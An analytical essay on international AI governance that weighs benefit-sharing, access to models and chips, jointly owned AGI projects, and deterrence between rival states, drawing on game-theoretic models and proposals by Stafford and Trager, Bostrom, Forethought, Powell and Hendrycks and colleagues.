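A leader that is ahead needs some reason to go on sharing. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, look for one in a mathematical model of a race between two states. (The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects nuclear sites and helps countries with civilian nuclear technology.) Each state has a stock of basic AI knowledge, which the model counts in discoveries, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. Each period then has four steps:

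1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. Research may produce a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states equally.
3. Each discovery that advances the frontier has some chance of being "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gains something in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss in every later period.
4. If the race continues, the state with more knowledge may give some of it to the other.

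An ordinary discovery also benefits the states that have it. If only one state has it, that state gets its full value in every period. Once both states have it, they split the value.

Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the transformative breakthrough for itself. If the leader ever fails to share, or the laggard starts researching again, the deal ends for good. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without doing its own research, the leader is certain to win, and only one state's research can cause accidents.

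Stafford and Trager work through a case in which the chance of a discovery is 40% per period and a discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative. Each state's research causes expected accident damage of 0.25 to each state. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period, the winner of the race gains 1 per period, and the loser loses 4. Each period counts for 5% less than the one before.

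| Leader's head start | Does the laggard accept? | Does the leader keep sharing? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | No | Yes | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes | Deal |
| 3 or more | Yes | No | Race |

Without a deal, a laggard will never drop out, because research is worthwhile even if it has no hope of winning. A discovery that both states have is worth 0.45 per period to each, or about 8.6 in present value. With a 40% chance of success, a period of research gains a laggard about 3.4 on average and loses it 1.25, including losses from its own accidents. Under the deal, it acquires knowledge at the same rate and avoids the 1.25 loss. It refuses only when it is close enough to have a good chance of winning the big prize.

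The leader loses the same 8.6 by handing over a discovery. If it keeps the discovery, the race resumes, but it loses only about 2.7 in present value from the laggard's accidents before the race is likely to end. Fear of accidents is therefore not enough to keep this leader sharing. It would also have to fear that the laggard will overtake it, and that fear is too small once the gap reaches three discoveries.

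Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large. It does not arise in every case. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal. If accidents do enough damage, the leader will share across any gap. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, no gap allows a deal. Lower stakes can also prevent a deal. When the loser's penalty falls from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept at any gap, but the leader no longer cares enough about losing to share.

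This result is a problem for reassurance because rivals most fear a leader with a commanding lead, and in the Goldilocks case such a leader stops sharing. The windfall clause had a similar weakness, since the company furthest ahead gained least by signing. A laggard also has reason to close the gap before it negotiates. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that states that expect to be paid for slowing down may speed up first to gain bargaining power.

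The deal can hold despite some secrecy. Stafford and Trager found cases where cheating is not worthwhile for a laggard that can research in secret, for example when the breakthrough is far off or accidents would be very harmful. The deal can also hold when the leader can hide its discoveries, with the leader handing over one discovery on a fixed schedule. But this version can collapse by bad luck, because a leader that has made no progress has nothing to hand over, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating. Stafford and Trager suggest that large-scale cheating would show up in hiring and equipment purchases.

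Payments are less reliable in some of these cases. If the leader only pays the laggard to stay out of the race, the technological gap keeps growing until the laggard could not usefully race again, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and would rejoin the race shortly before that point. The leader foresees that and would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the bargain fails from the start. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard strong enough to threaten a return. For some parameter values in the model, however, payments work where sharing knowledge does not.

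In a footnote, Stafford and Trager group API access with payments as ways for the leader to compensate the laggard without teaching it how the technology works. A rival that only queries American models over the internet gets the benefits but learns little about building its own, so its threat to resume racing fades, as it would if it received only payments.

The model leaves out attacks and sabotage between the two states. It also leaves out any moves after the breakthrough, including what a victorious leader does next. The loser's penalty is the same whether it raced or took the deal, so the deal rewards the laggard for accepting second place without making second place safer.

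### Grades of access

A leading state could offer rivals anything from a user account to a full copy of its best model. These forms of access differ most in how easily the state can revoke them.

| What the rival gets | How the leader can withdraw it | What the rival has left |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored remote use of current models | Close the accounts | Past results only |
| Older or narrow models | Close the accounts, unless it has handed over copies | Past results or ageing copies, but substitutes are easier to find |
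| Computing power for running models but not training them | Reassign the machines | Its own data and software, with less to run them on |
| Chips on its own soil | Refuse replacements and support | Working chips until they wear out or fall behind |
| Model weights | It cannot | A working copy |

Letting the rival use AI systems remotely gives the leader the most control, because the leader can filter the answers or end the service. Narrow models, built for a single purpose such as health care, are easier for the leader to test for dangers than general ones. Lending computing power gives the rival more freedom, because it can choose what to run. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could classify the work on their machines to check that nobody is training a risky model. Chips are harder to control once they have been exported, and the leader cannot take back copies of model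 weights.

Benefits that the leader can switch off reassure rivals least. *Sharing the AI Windfall* notes that benefits that are easy to revoke, such as API access, need more credibility behind them. Dennis and colleagues describe how a country could come to rely on foreign AI for its economic growth and public services, and the supplier could then threaten to cut it off unless it adopts certain policies. A leader could also restrict trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to ease the restriction in exchange for concessions.

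Withdrawing access can leave the recipient worse off than if it had never accepted. The more a rival cuts back its own AI programme because it relies on the promise, the more confident it must be that the leader will deliver. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, acting now was worth 70 to the rival. Suppose the chance of subordination is 0.1, falling behind is worth 60, and the promised share adds 30. The rival then waits as long as it puts the chance of delivery above about 0.59. If it has run down its own programme, so that a broken promise leaves it with 45 instead of 60, it waits only if it puts that chance above about 0.73.

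The kinds of access that the leading state cannot revoke are also the ones that spread dangerous capabilities the most. Dennis and colleagues list surveillance, biological weapons and other misuse among the risks, and note that capabilities can become practically impossible to recall once they have spread widely. They add that sharing which narrows the gap may tempt a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. O'Keefe worries that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the chips and the model weights. Aschenbrenner thinks that a country with a stolen copy of an AI able to do AI research could start its own rapid advance to superintelligence, and the same would be true of a country that was given a copy.

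American export policy has reflected both concerns. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), a rule from the last days of the Biden administration regulated sales of the most powerful chips and the storage of advanced model weights abroad, though the Trump administration soon signalled plans to repeal it.

The grades are less separate than the table suggests, because weights are of limited use without chips to run them, and chips are of limited use without skilled people. A leader could therefore hand over one ingredient and keep control of another. Keeping control of chips would restrain a country with no computing power of its own, but it would restrain China much less. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that a chip China could already make cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, although he was unsure how many China could produce.

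### Replies to the proliferation objection

Sharing by a leading state may add little danger if much of the technology will spread anyway. Dennis and colleagues observe that most of the world could already download models near the frontier. But a rival that can get nearly the same models without a deal has little reason to give anything up for access. The offer is most valuable when the leader has something nobody else can match, which is also when Dennis and colleagues expect leading states to be most reluctant to share.

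Another reply is to keep the controls but build them into the hardware. Future chips might block certain kinds of work, such as very large training runs, even in a foreign data centre. Dennis and colleagues say that such mechanisms need substantial further research, and O'Keefe says that nobody yet knows how well they would withstand a well-resourced adversary, which China would be. Even a perfect mechanism would bring back the original difficulty, because the rival would be relying on chips that its competitor had designed to restrict what it could do with them.

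The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) advises Washington to offer other countries useful AI applications so that they feel less need for frontier computing power of their own. It also supports building data centres in the Gulf, with safeguards to keep the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing power. These proposals apply the access argument to friendly states. A country that expects American protection can tolerate dependence on American machines much more easily than one that fears American attack.

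*Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes giving competitors defensive tools, such as narrow models that help protect against biological weapons or cyberattacks. In return, competitors would stop certain high-risk AI development and not steal model weights. Unlike money or medicines, these tools address security directly. Such sharing between rivals has a modest precedent. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States gives China data from tracking objects in space, to prevent collisions between satellites. Both countries lose if satellites collide, so the United States gives up little by sharing the data.

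Defensive tools have three limits. First, some defences upset the balance they are supposed to protect. *Sharing the AI Windfall* itself warns that better missile defence could undermine nuclear deterrence. Second, defensive cyber tools can often be used to attack, because a model that finds weaknesses in one's own systems can usually find them in someone else's. Third, a government may not want its adversary's software guarding its networks. Tools that the rival can inspect and run for itself would ease this worry, but the leader could not take them back.

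The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, doubts that Beijing would keep its side of any such bargain. It argues that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its national power to block enforcement against it. This objection is strongest for chips and model weights, because the leader has nothing left to withhold once it has delivered them. It is weaker for remote use, because a supplier that sees cheating can end the service without first winning a legal case.

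A bargain could also move in small steps that each side can reverse. *Sharing the AI Windfall* gives the example of China halting its most advanced AI work without dismantling the programme, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. This follows the logic of Stafford and Trager's model, in which the leader keeps its promise because the laggard could race again. Aschenbrenner fears this ability to restart, since China could also use it in secret. The two governments would have to agree on how long a restart should take, and Beijing would want weeks while Washington would want years.

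## Sharing control through jointly owned projects

A rival that has only paused its own AI programme is safe as long as it can still catch up. Once the leader's AI begins to speed up AI research, a delay of a few weeks might be too long. Part-ownership of the leading project would remove the need to catch up, because the rival would own part of the world's most capable systems.

The strongest argument for sharing control is that most of what a leading state can promise, whether profits, access or non-interference, comes due after it has gained a decisive strategic advantage. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that a state with such an advantage might be able to break nearly all its earlier commitments with little consequence. Even if its promises are sincere today, a different government may be in office by then.

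Before the decisive systems exist, a rival that fears domination needs a say in what the project trains, whom the finished AI obeys and whether anyone may deploy it. The argument for shared control fails, though, if the leader can ignore the rival's say when it matters most.

### Four designs for a joint project

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, draws on Intelsat, the consortium through which the United States and its allies built a global network of communications satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar think Washington could accept a similar arrangement for AGI, in which the United States would hold the largest share of the votes but need some allied support for the most important decisions. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns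 the idea into a plain-English draft treaty, published as tentative work in progress.

The treaty would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the chip industry. Members would invest in the project, earn returns and ban frontier training runs outside it. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

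The philosopher Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, prefers to use ordinary companies. People and governments everywhere, including America's rivals, could buy shares in the firms that build AGI, perhaps with a limit of 20% per country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Part of Bostrom's case is practical, because company law already exists, investors trust it, and today's AI industry is already fairly close to this model.

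Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. The United States and China might champion it together, and any country could join. Members would forbid training runs elsewhere above a set amount of computation. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 needed by the estimate Belfield uses. It does not discuss whether such a ban is politically feasible. Such proposals are often called "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory funded jointly by its member states. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review several that reserve the riskiest development for one joint laboratory. Some add a higher limit that even the laboratory could not cross.

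In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a partnership between the American government, allied democracies and Western technology companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries share the costs and get technology and aircraft according to what they put in.

| | Satellite-style consortium | Open global investment | Single consortium (MAGIC) | Allied partnership |
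|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | US 52%, other founders 15% together, the rest for other states and investors | Shareholders around the world | Member states together | The US, its allies and Western companies |
| Who votes | Countries, in proportion to equity | Shareholders, by class of share | No voting rules proposed | Allied governments, with the US leading |
| Who hosts the machines | Half in the US, half in other founding states | Mainly the host country, with some abroad | A neutral country such as Singapore | One consolidated cluster |
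| Who holds the weights | Founders, each with an encrypted part | The company, perhaps with copies abroad | The secure facility | The partnership |
| May rivals join? | Yes, but not as founders | Yes, by buying shares | Yes | No |

### What each right gives a rival

Dividends can give a rival money without giving it any influence. The companies Bostrom proposes could issue several classes of share, such as class A with one vote each and class C with 1,000. If a company had 990 class A shares and 10 class C shares, all with equal dividends, a rival that bought 200 class A shares would receive 20% of the payouts but cast 200 of 10,990 votes, less than 2%. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread too, but he suggests that the classes with more votes could be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. He also argues that a visible shareholding may reassure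 people more than the hope that a rich winner will be generous. That is plausible for investors who worry about missing out on the gains, but less so for a government that worries about military attack.

Without information about what the project is building, a rival government has to guess, and fear will make it guess badly. But the same information helps the rival build its own systems, so the proposed projects would limit access to it. MAGIC would vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest giving full technical access to a few founders and less to those who join later.

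How much influence a state gets from its share of the votes depends on the voting rule. Suppose the leader has 40% of the votes (the cap that Intelsat eventually placed on the American share), the rival has 20%, other states have 40%, and major decisions need two-thirds. The leader can block any major decision, because everyone else together has only 60%, but it needs almost 27 more points to pass one. The rival can neither pass nor block a major decision alone. The leader and the other states can outvote it with 80%, and it would have to win over a little more than 13 points to block them.

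To have a veto of its own, the rival would need more than a third of the votes. If it held 34% and the other states 26%, the leader and those states would reach only 66%, and no major decision could pass without both the leader and the rival. Major decisions would then deadlock whenever the two disagreed. The effect of a deadlock depends on which decision needs a two-thirds vote. If deployment needs one, a blocking minority can keep a dangerous system switched off, but if stopping a deployment needs one, the leader can use its 40% to keep the system running.

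A rival would get less than this under Forethought's figures. The United States, with 52%, could settle ordinary questions alone. Together, it and the other founders would have 67%, just enough to settle major ones. If China joined and bought all of the 23% on sale to non-founders, it would still need about ten more percentage points to block a major decision.

The United States may also have more power than its 52% share suggests. Companies can buy part of the 23% but get no votes with it. If they bought all of it and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could pass major decisions alone. The main proposal guards against this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, but the draft treaty omits that condition. Enforcing the project's agreements also counts as a major decision, so the United States could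 block a penalty for its own breach unless the treaty barred members from voting on their own cases.

Technology could make a formal veto physically enforceable. Under a scheme that Bostrom describes, each of M countries holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which run only while they receive messages from at least N countries. Stopping them requires M − N + 1 countries to withhold their messages. With nine countries and N set at four, any six could stop the project. With N set at nine, any single country could stop it, even the most obstructive one.

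A state can seize or switch off data centres on its soil without anyone's consent, and it can likewise run a model if it has a full copy of the weights. Forethought would give founders only parts of the weights, which they could decrypt if two-thirds of them agreed. It mentions Shamir's secret sharing as one method. To require six holders out of nine, the designer hides the key in a random curve that six points determine completely, then gives each holder one point. Any six holders can reconstruct the curve and read off the key, but five learn nothing about it. This protects a stored model well, but a running model is harder to protect because the chips need the decrypted weights, and half of those chips would be in the United States.

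### If the host seizes the data centre

Voting rights work only as long as the host accepts the results. Suppose a rival with 34% of the votes blocks the deployment of a system that could locate its missile submarines, and the leader's government takes over the data centre and deploys the system anyway. The rival's dividends stop, its information becomes outdated, and the leader has full control despite holding only 40% of the votes. The vote still had some value because it forced the leader to break the agreement openly, which warned the rival, but that warning helps only if the rival can still respond.

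The American government might not need soldiers to seize control of an AGI company. Bostrom lists the legal powers it already uses on defence companies. It can restrict what foreigners may learn, cap foreign ownership, limit foreign investors' voting rights and order the companies to give its contracts priority. These powers could leave China with shares in the AGI company that bring it only dividends.

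In the earlier numerical example, the offer persuaded the rival to wait when the chance of subordination was 0.1 but not when it was 0.3. Suppose the rival sees a 0.3 chance that the host will seize the project and use it for domination. A vote that the host can ignore leaves that chance unchanged, so the rival still acts. If the rival also has a switch that would disable the seized machines two times out of three, the chance falls to 0.1 and the rival waits. The rival would wait with any switch that works at least 45% of the time.

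Bostrom proposes several safeguards against seizure:

- treaties and public pledges to respect the company's property
- data centres and copies of the weights in other countries
- remote switches of the kind described above
- a wide circle of investors, so that influential people at home and abroad would lose money from a confiscation

He compares the investors to the prominent local families whom multinational companies take on as partners in countries with weak courts. Such investors should deter a government that wants the company's profits. They would do less to deter a government that wanted military supremacy, because it could compensate its own citizens and expel only the foreign shareholders. The switches and the machines abroad would still work in that case, so they matter most to a rival.

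They are also what a leader is least likely to accept. Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another posting of the 2026 design, concedes in a footnote that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" shared kill switches. It offers a milder version, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and may destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. That would deny a cheating host everyone else's chips, but the host would keep its own.

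### Including the rival or uniting against it

Belfield considers a project shared by the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable". Frontier AI has many military uses, unlike CERN's physics, and he thinks the risk of espionage is very high. He still expects an allied project to provoke adversaries less than a purely American one. A clearer lead would reduce the pressure to rush, and it would be harder to turn several governments towards abuse than one. He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, and places the allied project first for peacefulness and last for feasibility.

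But a clearer lead is what a rival fears. In the earlier breakdown, a rival that was certain a decisive advantage was possible gave the leader a 0.75 chance of getting it and a 0.4 chance of abusing it, so t was 0.3. Suppose pooling the allies' money, chips and talent raises the chance of getting it to 0.9. The rival is then less afraid only if it believes the allies would restrain the leader enough to bring the chance of abuse below a third. Beijing may doubt that governments that host American troops or enforce American export controls would restrain the leader that much. Belfield's wider plan would also withhold the best chips from states outside his system of safeguards, and it leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of five phases.

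The 2026 Forethought design falls between an allied project and an inclusive one. China could join, but not as a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to found the project with it. Taiwan is not a founder either, to make Chinese membership more likely. If China stayed out but gave up frontier training, it would get restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products and a commitment that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would also get part of the 10% of equity reserved for co-operating countries. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among countries and half by population, so if every country qualified, China would get about 0.9% of the project. If China kept training frontier models, the members would cut it out of all AI-related trade.

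The commitment on sovereignty directly addresses the rival's main fear. But only founders would hold the switches and the parts of the weights, so China could not enforce the commitment, even as a member.

Bargaining power explains much of this arrangement. The Netherlands and Japan get founders' rights because they can threaten to withhold equipment that American chipmakers need. Forethought suggests that the allies should form a coalition before negotiating with Washington. China has less to withhold but could make more serious threats. Forethought lists cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war among the threats that might persuade the United States not to build AGI alone, though it does not expect such threats in present conditions.

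The inclusive designs also have features that could alarm rivals. Bostrom suggests that governments might restrict competitors' access to advanced chips to help a single company reach AGI first. China would then be buying shares in a company whose lead depended partly on holding China back. He concedes that shareholding on present terms is "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals abandon their own AGI programmes, but he hopes that it would make those programmes less urgent, and that rivals might step back if racing came to look extremely dangerous for everyone.

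MAGIC would give China the most equal place, but it depends on a worldwide ban that China would have to accept. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for halting development rather than sharing it, also holds that no agreement is viable without both the United States and China. Bostrom thinks the two countries are very unlikely to close their own projects in favour of a joint one. He adds that if circumstances changed enough to make that possible, they might also make his company model acceptable. He accepts that some states would still rather join an intergovernmental project than trust an American firm.

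### Slowness, leaks and concentrated power

Treaties can take years to negotiate, and Bostrom doubts that an international laboratory could match the pace of private companies. MacAskill and Hadshar reply that Intelsat's members signed their first agreement within two years of the American law that started the process, because few states took part and the harder questions were left for later. Both shortcuts are bad for a rival, because a small founding group is likely to exclude it and a provisional agreement locks in the leader's advantage for the period that matters most. Forethought's draft treaty puts off the final terms until 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever comes first. By then, a leader with a decisive advantage would not need anyone's agreement. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its dominance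 to grow.

A rival's voting rights in the project could also become worthless if votes take too long. Bostrom compares rapid progress in AI to a military campaign, in which field commanders have to make decisions themselves. The faster AI advances, the more depends on the few people running the project day to day. A rival might then gain more from having its own engineers work on the project than from a seat on a board that meets every few months.

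Leaks are the most serious practical objection. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that preventing the technology from spreading would be "hard, if not impossible" in a multinational project, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable. Hausenloy and colleagues propose isolated computers, background checks, separate teams and prison terms for disclosure. They cite the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. This is a poor precedent because the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the project's bomb designs to Moscow. Their better proposal is to let many countries join the ban on outside development but only a few take part in the most sensitive research. That would reduce leaks, but it would also keep members, including rivals, from seeing the work they most want to check.

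A single project would also concentrate power. Forethought gives this as one of its main reasons for hesitating over an international project, and its author says in a footnote that they have grown more doubtful since first writing the proposal. But Forethought argues that a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian than one democracy alone, because each member fears domination by the others and will insist on checks. The draft treaty would let members limit what the AI may be trained to value, so that it is not loyal to any one country or person. Bostrom thinks that a powerful company and a powerful government would check each other, and leaves open whether there should be one AGI company or several.

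These replies work best for states inside the coalition that hold real vetoes. A monopoly also raises the reward for seizing the project. If a government took over one of several competing companies, the other companies could still catch up, but if it took over the only project allowed to build advanced AI, nobody else would have anything comparable.

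## The sceptics' case that control matters more than access

A rival can enjoy profits, access and voting rights only while it remains independent. Sceptics of benefit-sharing build on this point in four steps:

1. A state puts its own survival first and will not trade it for wealth.
2. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage can stop sharing whenever it likes, because no other state can punish it.
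3. The rival foresees this and gives the promise little or no weight.
4. The rival therefore decides whether to act now much as it would have done without the promise.

The bluntest version of the claim about survival is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and write that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". They don't expect China to sit idle while the United States builds such a system and then accept American dictates.

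They also distinguish two degrees of superiority. With "subnuclear dominance", the leading state could subdue its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys their critical infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still work. With a "strategic monopoly", nuclear deterrence fails and the rivals' fate depends on the leading state. The sceptics' argument holds in full only for a strategic monopoly, because a country with working nuclear weapons can still retaliate against the worst betrayals.

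Patell and Guest explain why punishment would no longer deter a state from breaking its pledges, and call this the power shift problem. Today, other states refuse to deal with a government that breaks its word, but a state with a decisive advantage may no longer care. Financial penalties would also deter less, because a sum that looks enormous now could be trivial to an economy that AI had made many times larger. Katzke and Futerman argue that no realistic commitment between states can change a state's calculation when its survival is at stake.

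The leading state would be so rich that sharing would cost it little, so it might well keep its promise. Patell and Guest add that it would lose something by breaking its word, since it would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have outgrown its adversaries peacefully. But the rival would have no remedy if the leading state stopped sharing.

### War between states that understand each other

The theory behind the sceptics' argument comes from Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Most formal work at the time attributed war to poor information, which leads each side to misjudge the other's strength or resolve and bargain too hard. Powell argues that states may fight even when they know everything about each other. War destroys part of what they are fighting over, so some peaceful division would always leave both better off, but that division may depend on a promise that one side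 will later have reason to break.

In his model, two states divide a stream of benefits, and neither can bind itself to a future division. Either can go to war at any time, which gives the winner everything but destroys part of the stream. Power is shifting towards one of them. The declining state will keep the peace only if it expects at least as much as it could win by fighting now. The rising state can credibly promise only what it will still be willing to give once it is stronger. If the shift is large and fast enough, that amount is too small, and the declining state attacks before it grows weaker.

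Suppose, for illustration, that the leader and the rival each have a 50% chance of winning a war today, and that war destroys 20% of the benefits. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of the benefits to each, so both would do better with a permanent peace that gave the leader 0.55 and the rival 0.45. But if AI will soon raise the leader's chance of winning to 90%, the leader could then get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 by fighting and would accept no less, leaving the rival at most 0.28. The rival attacks now because 0.28 is less than 0.40. Even if the leader handed over all the benefits until the shift came, that would not be enough for a rival that cares about the long run.

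When both states give enough weight to the future, the rival attacks if

(rise in the leader's chance of winning) × (share that survives a war) > share that a war destroys

In the example, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than 0.2. A rise of up to 25 percentage points would not have provoked an attack.

This is a serious problem for benefit-sharing because, after the shift, the rival gets what its remaining strength can extract, whatever the leader pledged. A pledge of more than 0.28 is not believable, and a smaller one adds nothing because the leader would have to concede 0.28 anyway. The problem is worse if the leader has a decisive advantage, since a leader that could win easily and with little loss would have to concede almost nothing.

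Powell's conclusion depends on several assumptions. One is that the rival has a fair chance if it fights today. If the leader already had a 70% chance of winning, fighting would bring the rival only 0.24, and it would wait. RAND's doubts about whether strikes on AI projects would work therefore weaken the sceptics' case. The shift in power must also be fast. Katzke and Futerman argue that only extremely rapid progress could produce a decisive advantage, because other states could keep pace with gradual gains or step in to stop them. The rapid progress that rivals fear would therefore also make the leader's promises hard to believe. If AI spreads through economies slowly, as earlier industrial technologies did, rivals have less to fear and the promises are easier to believe.

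Powell also takes the coming shift as given, but a rising state may be able to limit its own future strength. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) gives the examples of states creating demilitarised zones or abandoning arms programmes. He finds that shifts in power never lead to war if both states have full information and can bargain over the sources of power. This supports the sceptics on the main question, because the bargain that prevents war in his model is over power itself. In AI, the equivalent would be a deal over chips, data centres and training runs.

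Better information does not always help, either. Powell points out that Britain began the 1930s unsure of Hitler's aims and offered him a series of concessions. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders understood him better and became more willing to fight. Likewise, openness about an AI programme would calm a rival only if what it revealed was reassuring.

Powell's article also shows that a government may choose a war that makes its country poorer if victory would help it stay in office. Benefit-sharing could give the population economic growth and better medicine but weaken the rulers by making the country dependent on foreign AI. A ruling party could therefore refuse an offer that was good for the country.

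### Deals that help the leader more

Sceptics can make another argument even if the leader keeps its promise in full. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states often refuse deals that would enrich both sides, because they fear that the partner will gain more and use its gains against them later. He expressed a state's satisfaction with a deal as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is the partner's gain, and k measures how much the gap worries it. Suppose a deal brings the rival 30 and the leader 90. With k at 0.3, the rival's satisfaction is 30 − 18 = 12, and it accepts. With k at 0.6, it is 30 − 36 = −6, and it refuses. The dividing line is at k = 0.5, and it stays there if both gains double, so a bigger deal on the same terms does not help. To win over a more worried rival, the leader must offer a larger fraction.

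A windfall clause that gave away a tenth of a company's profits would fall far short of this. Even if one rival received the whole tenth, it would accept only if k were below 0.125.

Grieco's objection does not apply to a pure gift. If the leader would have gained 120 anyway and gives 30 of it away, the gap between them falls from 120 to 60, and the rival is better off however much it cares about relative gains. The objection matters when accepting the offer makes the leader stronger than it would otherwise have been, as would often happen if the rival gave up its own AI programme in return.

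Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that concern about relative gains fades quickly as the number of states grows. Two states that cooperate both gain on everyone else, so a state that refuses may fall behind third parties. This gives many countries a good reason to accept American AI, since they care more about keeping up with their neighbours than about closing the gap with the United States. The argument applies much less to China, because, as Snidal accepted, relative gains matter most when only two states count, and competition at the frontier of AI is close to that.

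Powell replied, also in 1991, that states care about relative gains because a partner may turn its gains into military force. Where war is too destructive to be a real option, they can tolerate a partner that gains more. Nuclear weapons help make war between great powers that destructive. If James Fearon is right that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, a rival could accept a deal that benefits the leader more. If advanced AI did threaten nuclear forces, Grieco's concern would apply in full.

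### Deterrence or mutual restraint

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to prevent anyone from gaining a decisive advantage. Their plan, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Each great power would know that its rivals would sabotage any AI project that threatened to give it dominance over them. The rivals could start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on its power and cooling systems. Missiles and wider hostilities would come last.

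Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists by default, but governments must work to keep it stable. They say each government should make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build its data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish threatening projects from consumer services. Later, the powers might share off-switches. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades, and they expect states that want more capable AI to accept inspection so that others will let their projects proceed.

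Katzke and Futerman want the great powers to agree not to build superintelligence. They describe the problem as a trust dilemma, in which each side most prefers that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. People who favour racing often treat it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state that held back gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so verification need not be perfect.

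The conclusion depends on a state gaining little by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 12 rather than 2, each state would race whatever it believed about the other. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they think even a lone racer risks war, loss of control over its own system, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. A government that expected to manage those risks would not accept their numbers.

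Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities it would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of secret work. Katzke and Futerman reply that satellites could spot the huge data centres that a superintelligence project would need. Following the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, they argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often expose military secrets too. They therefore expect limits on AI in general to fail. But they think a superintelligence project could be kept separate from ordinary military computing, so inspectors could check it without seeing much else. They concede that this would become harder if developers learned to train such systems across many sites or with much less computing power.

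The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a pause would serve each state's own interest. In its model, two states choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from expert surveys. When the states are almost level, the fear of being overtaken tends to produce a race. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up. A mutual pause becomes stable if both states consider losing control of superintelligence bad enough relative to the benefits of winning.

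A smaller advantage for the winner also means that both states pause in a wider range of cases. In the model, that advantage depends on how hostile the states are, how quickly winning brings military power, and how far the benefits spill over to the loser. Benefit-sharing would increase the spill-over, so a believable promise to share might make a pause easier to agree on, even if it could not reassure a rival that faced an unrestrained leader.

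Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that deterrence could prevent a race, but they think sabotage would only delay AI progress and could escalate into war. If developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues add that AI, unlike aircraft or missiles, is hard to count. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already compromised its systems, so both could expect to win.

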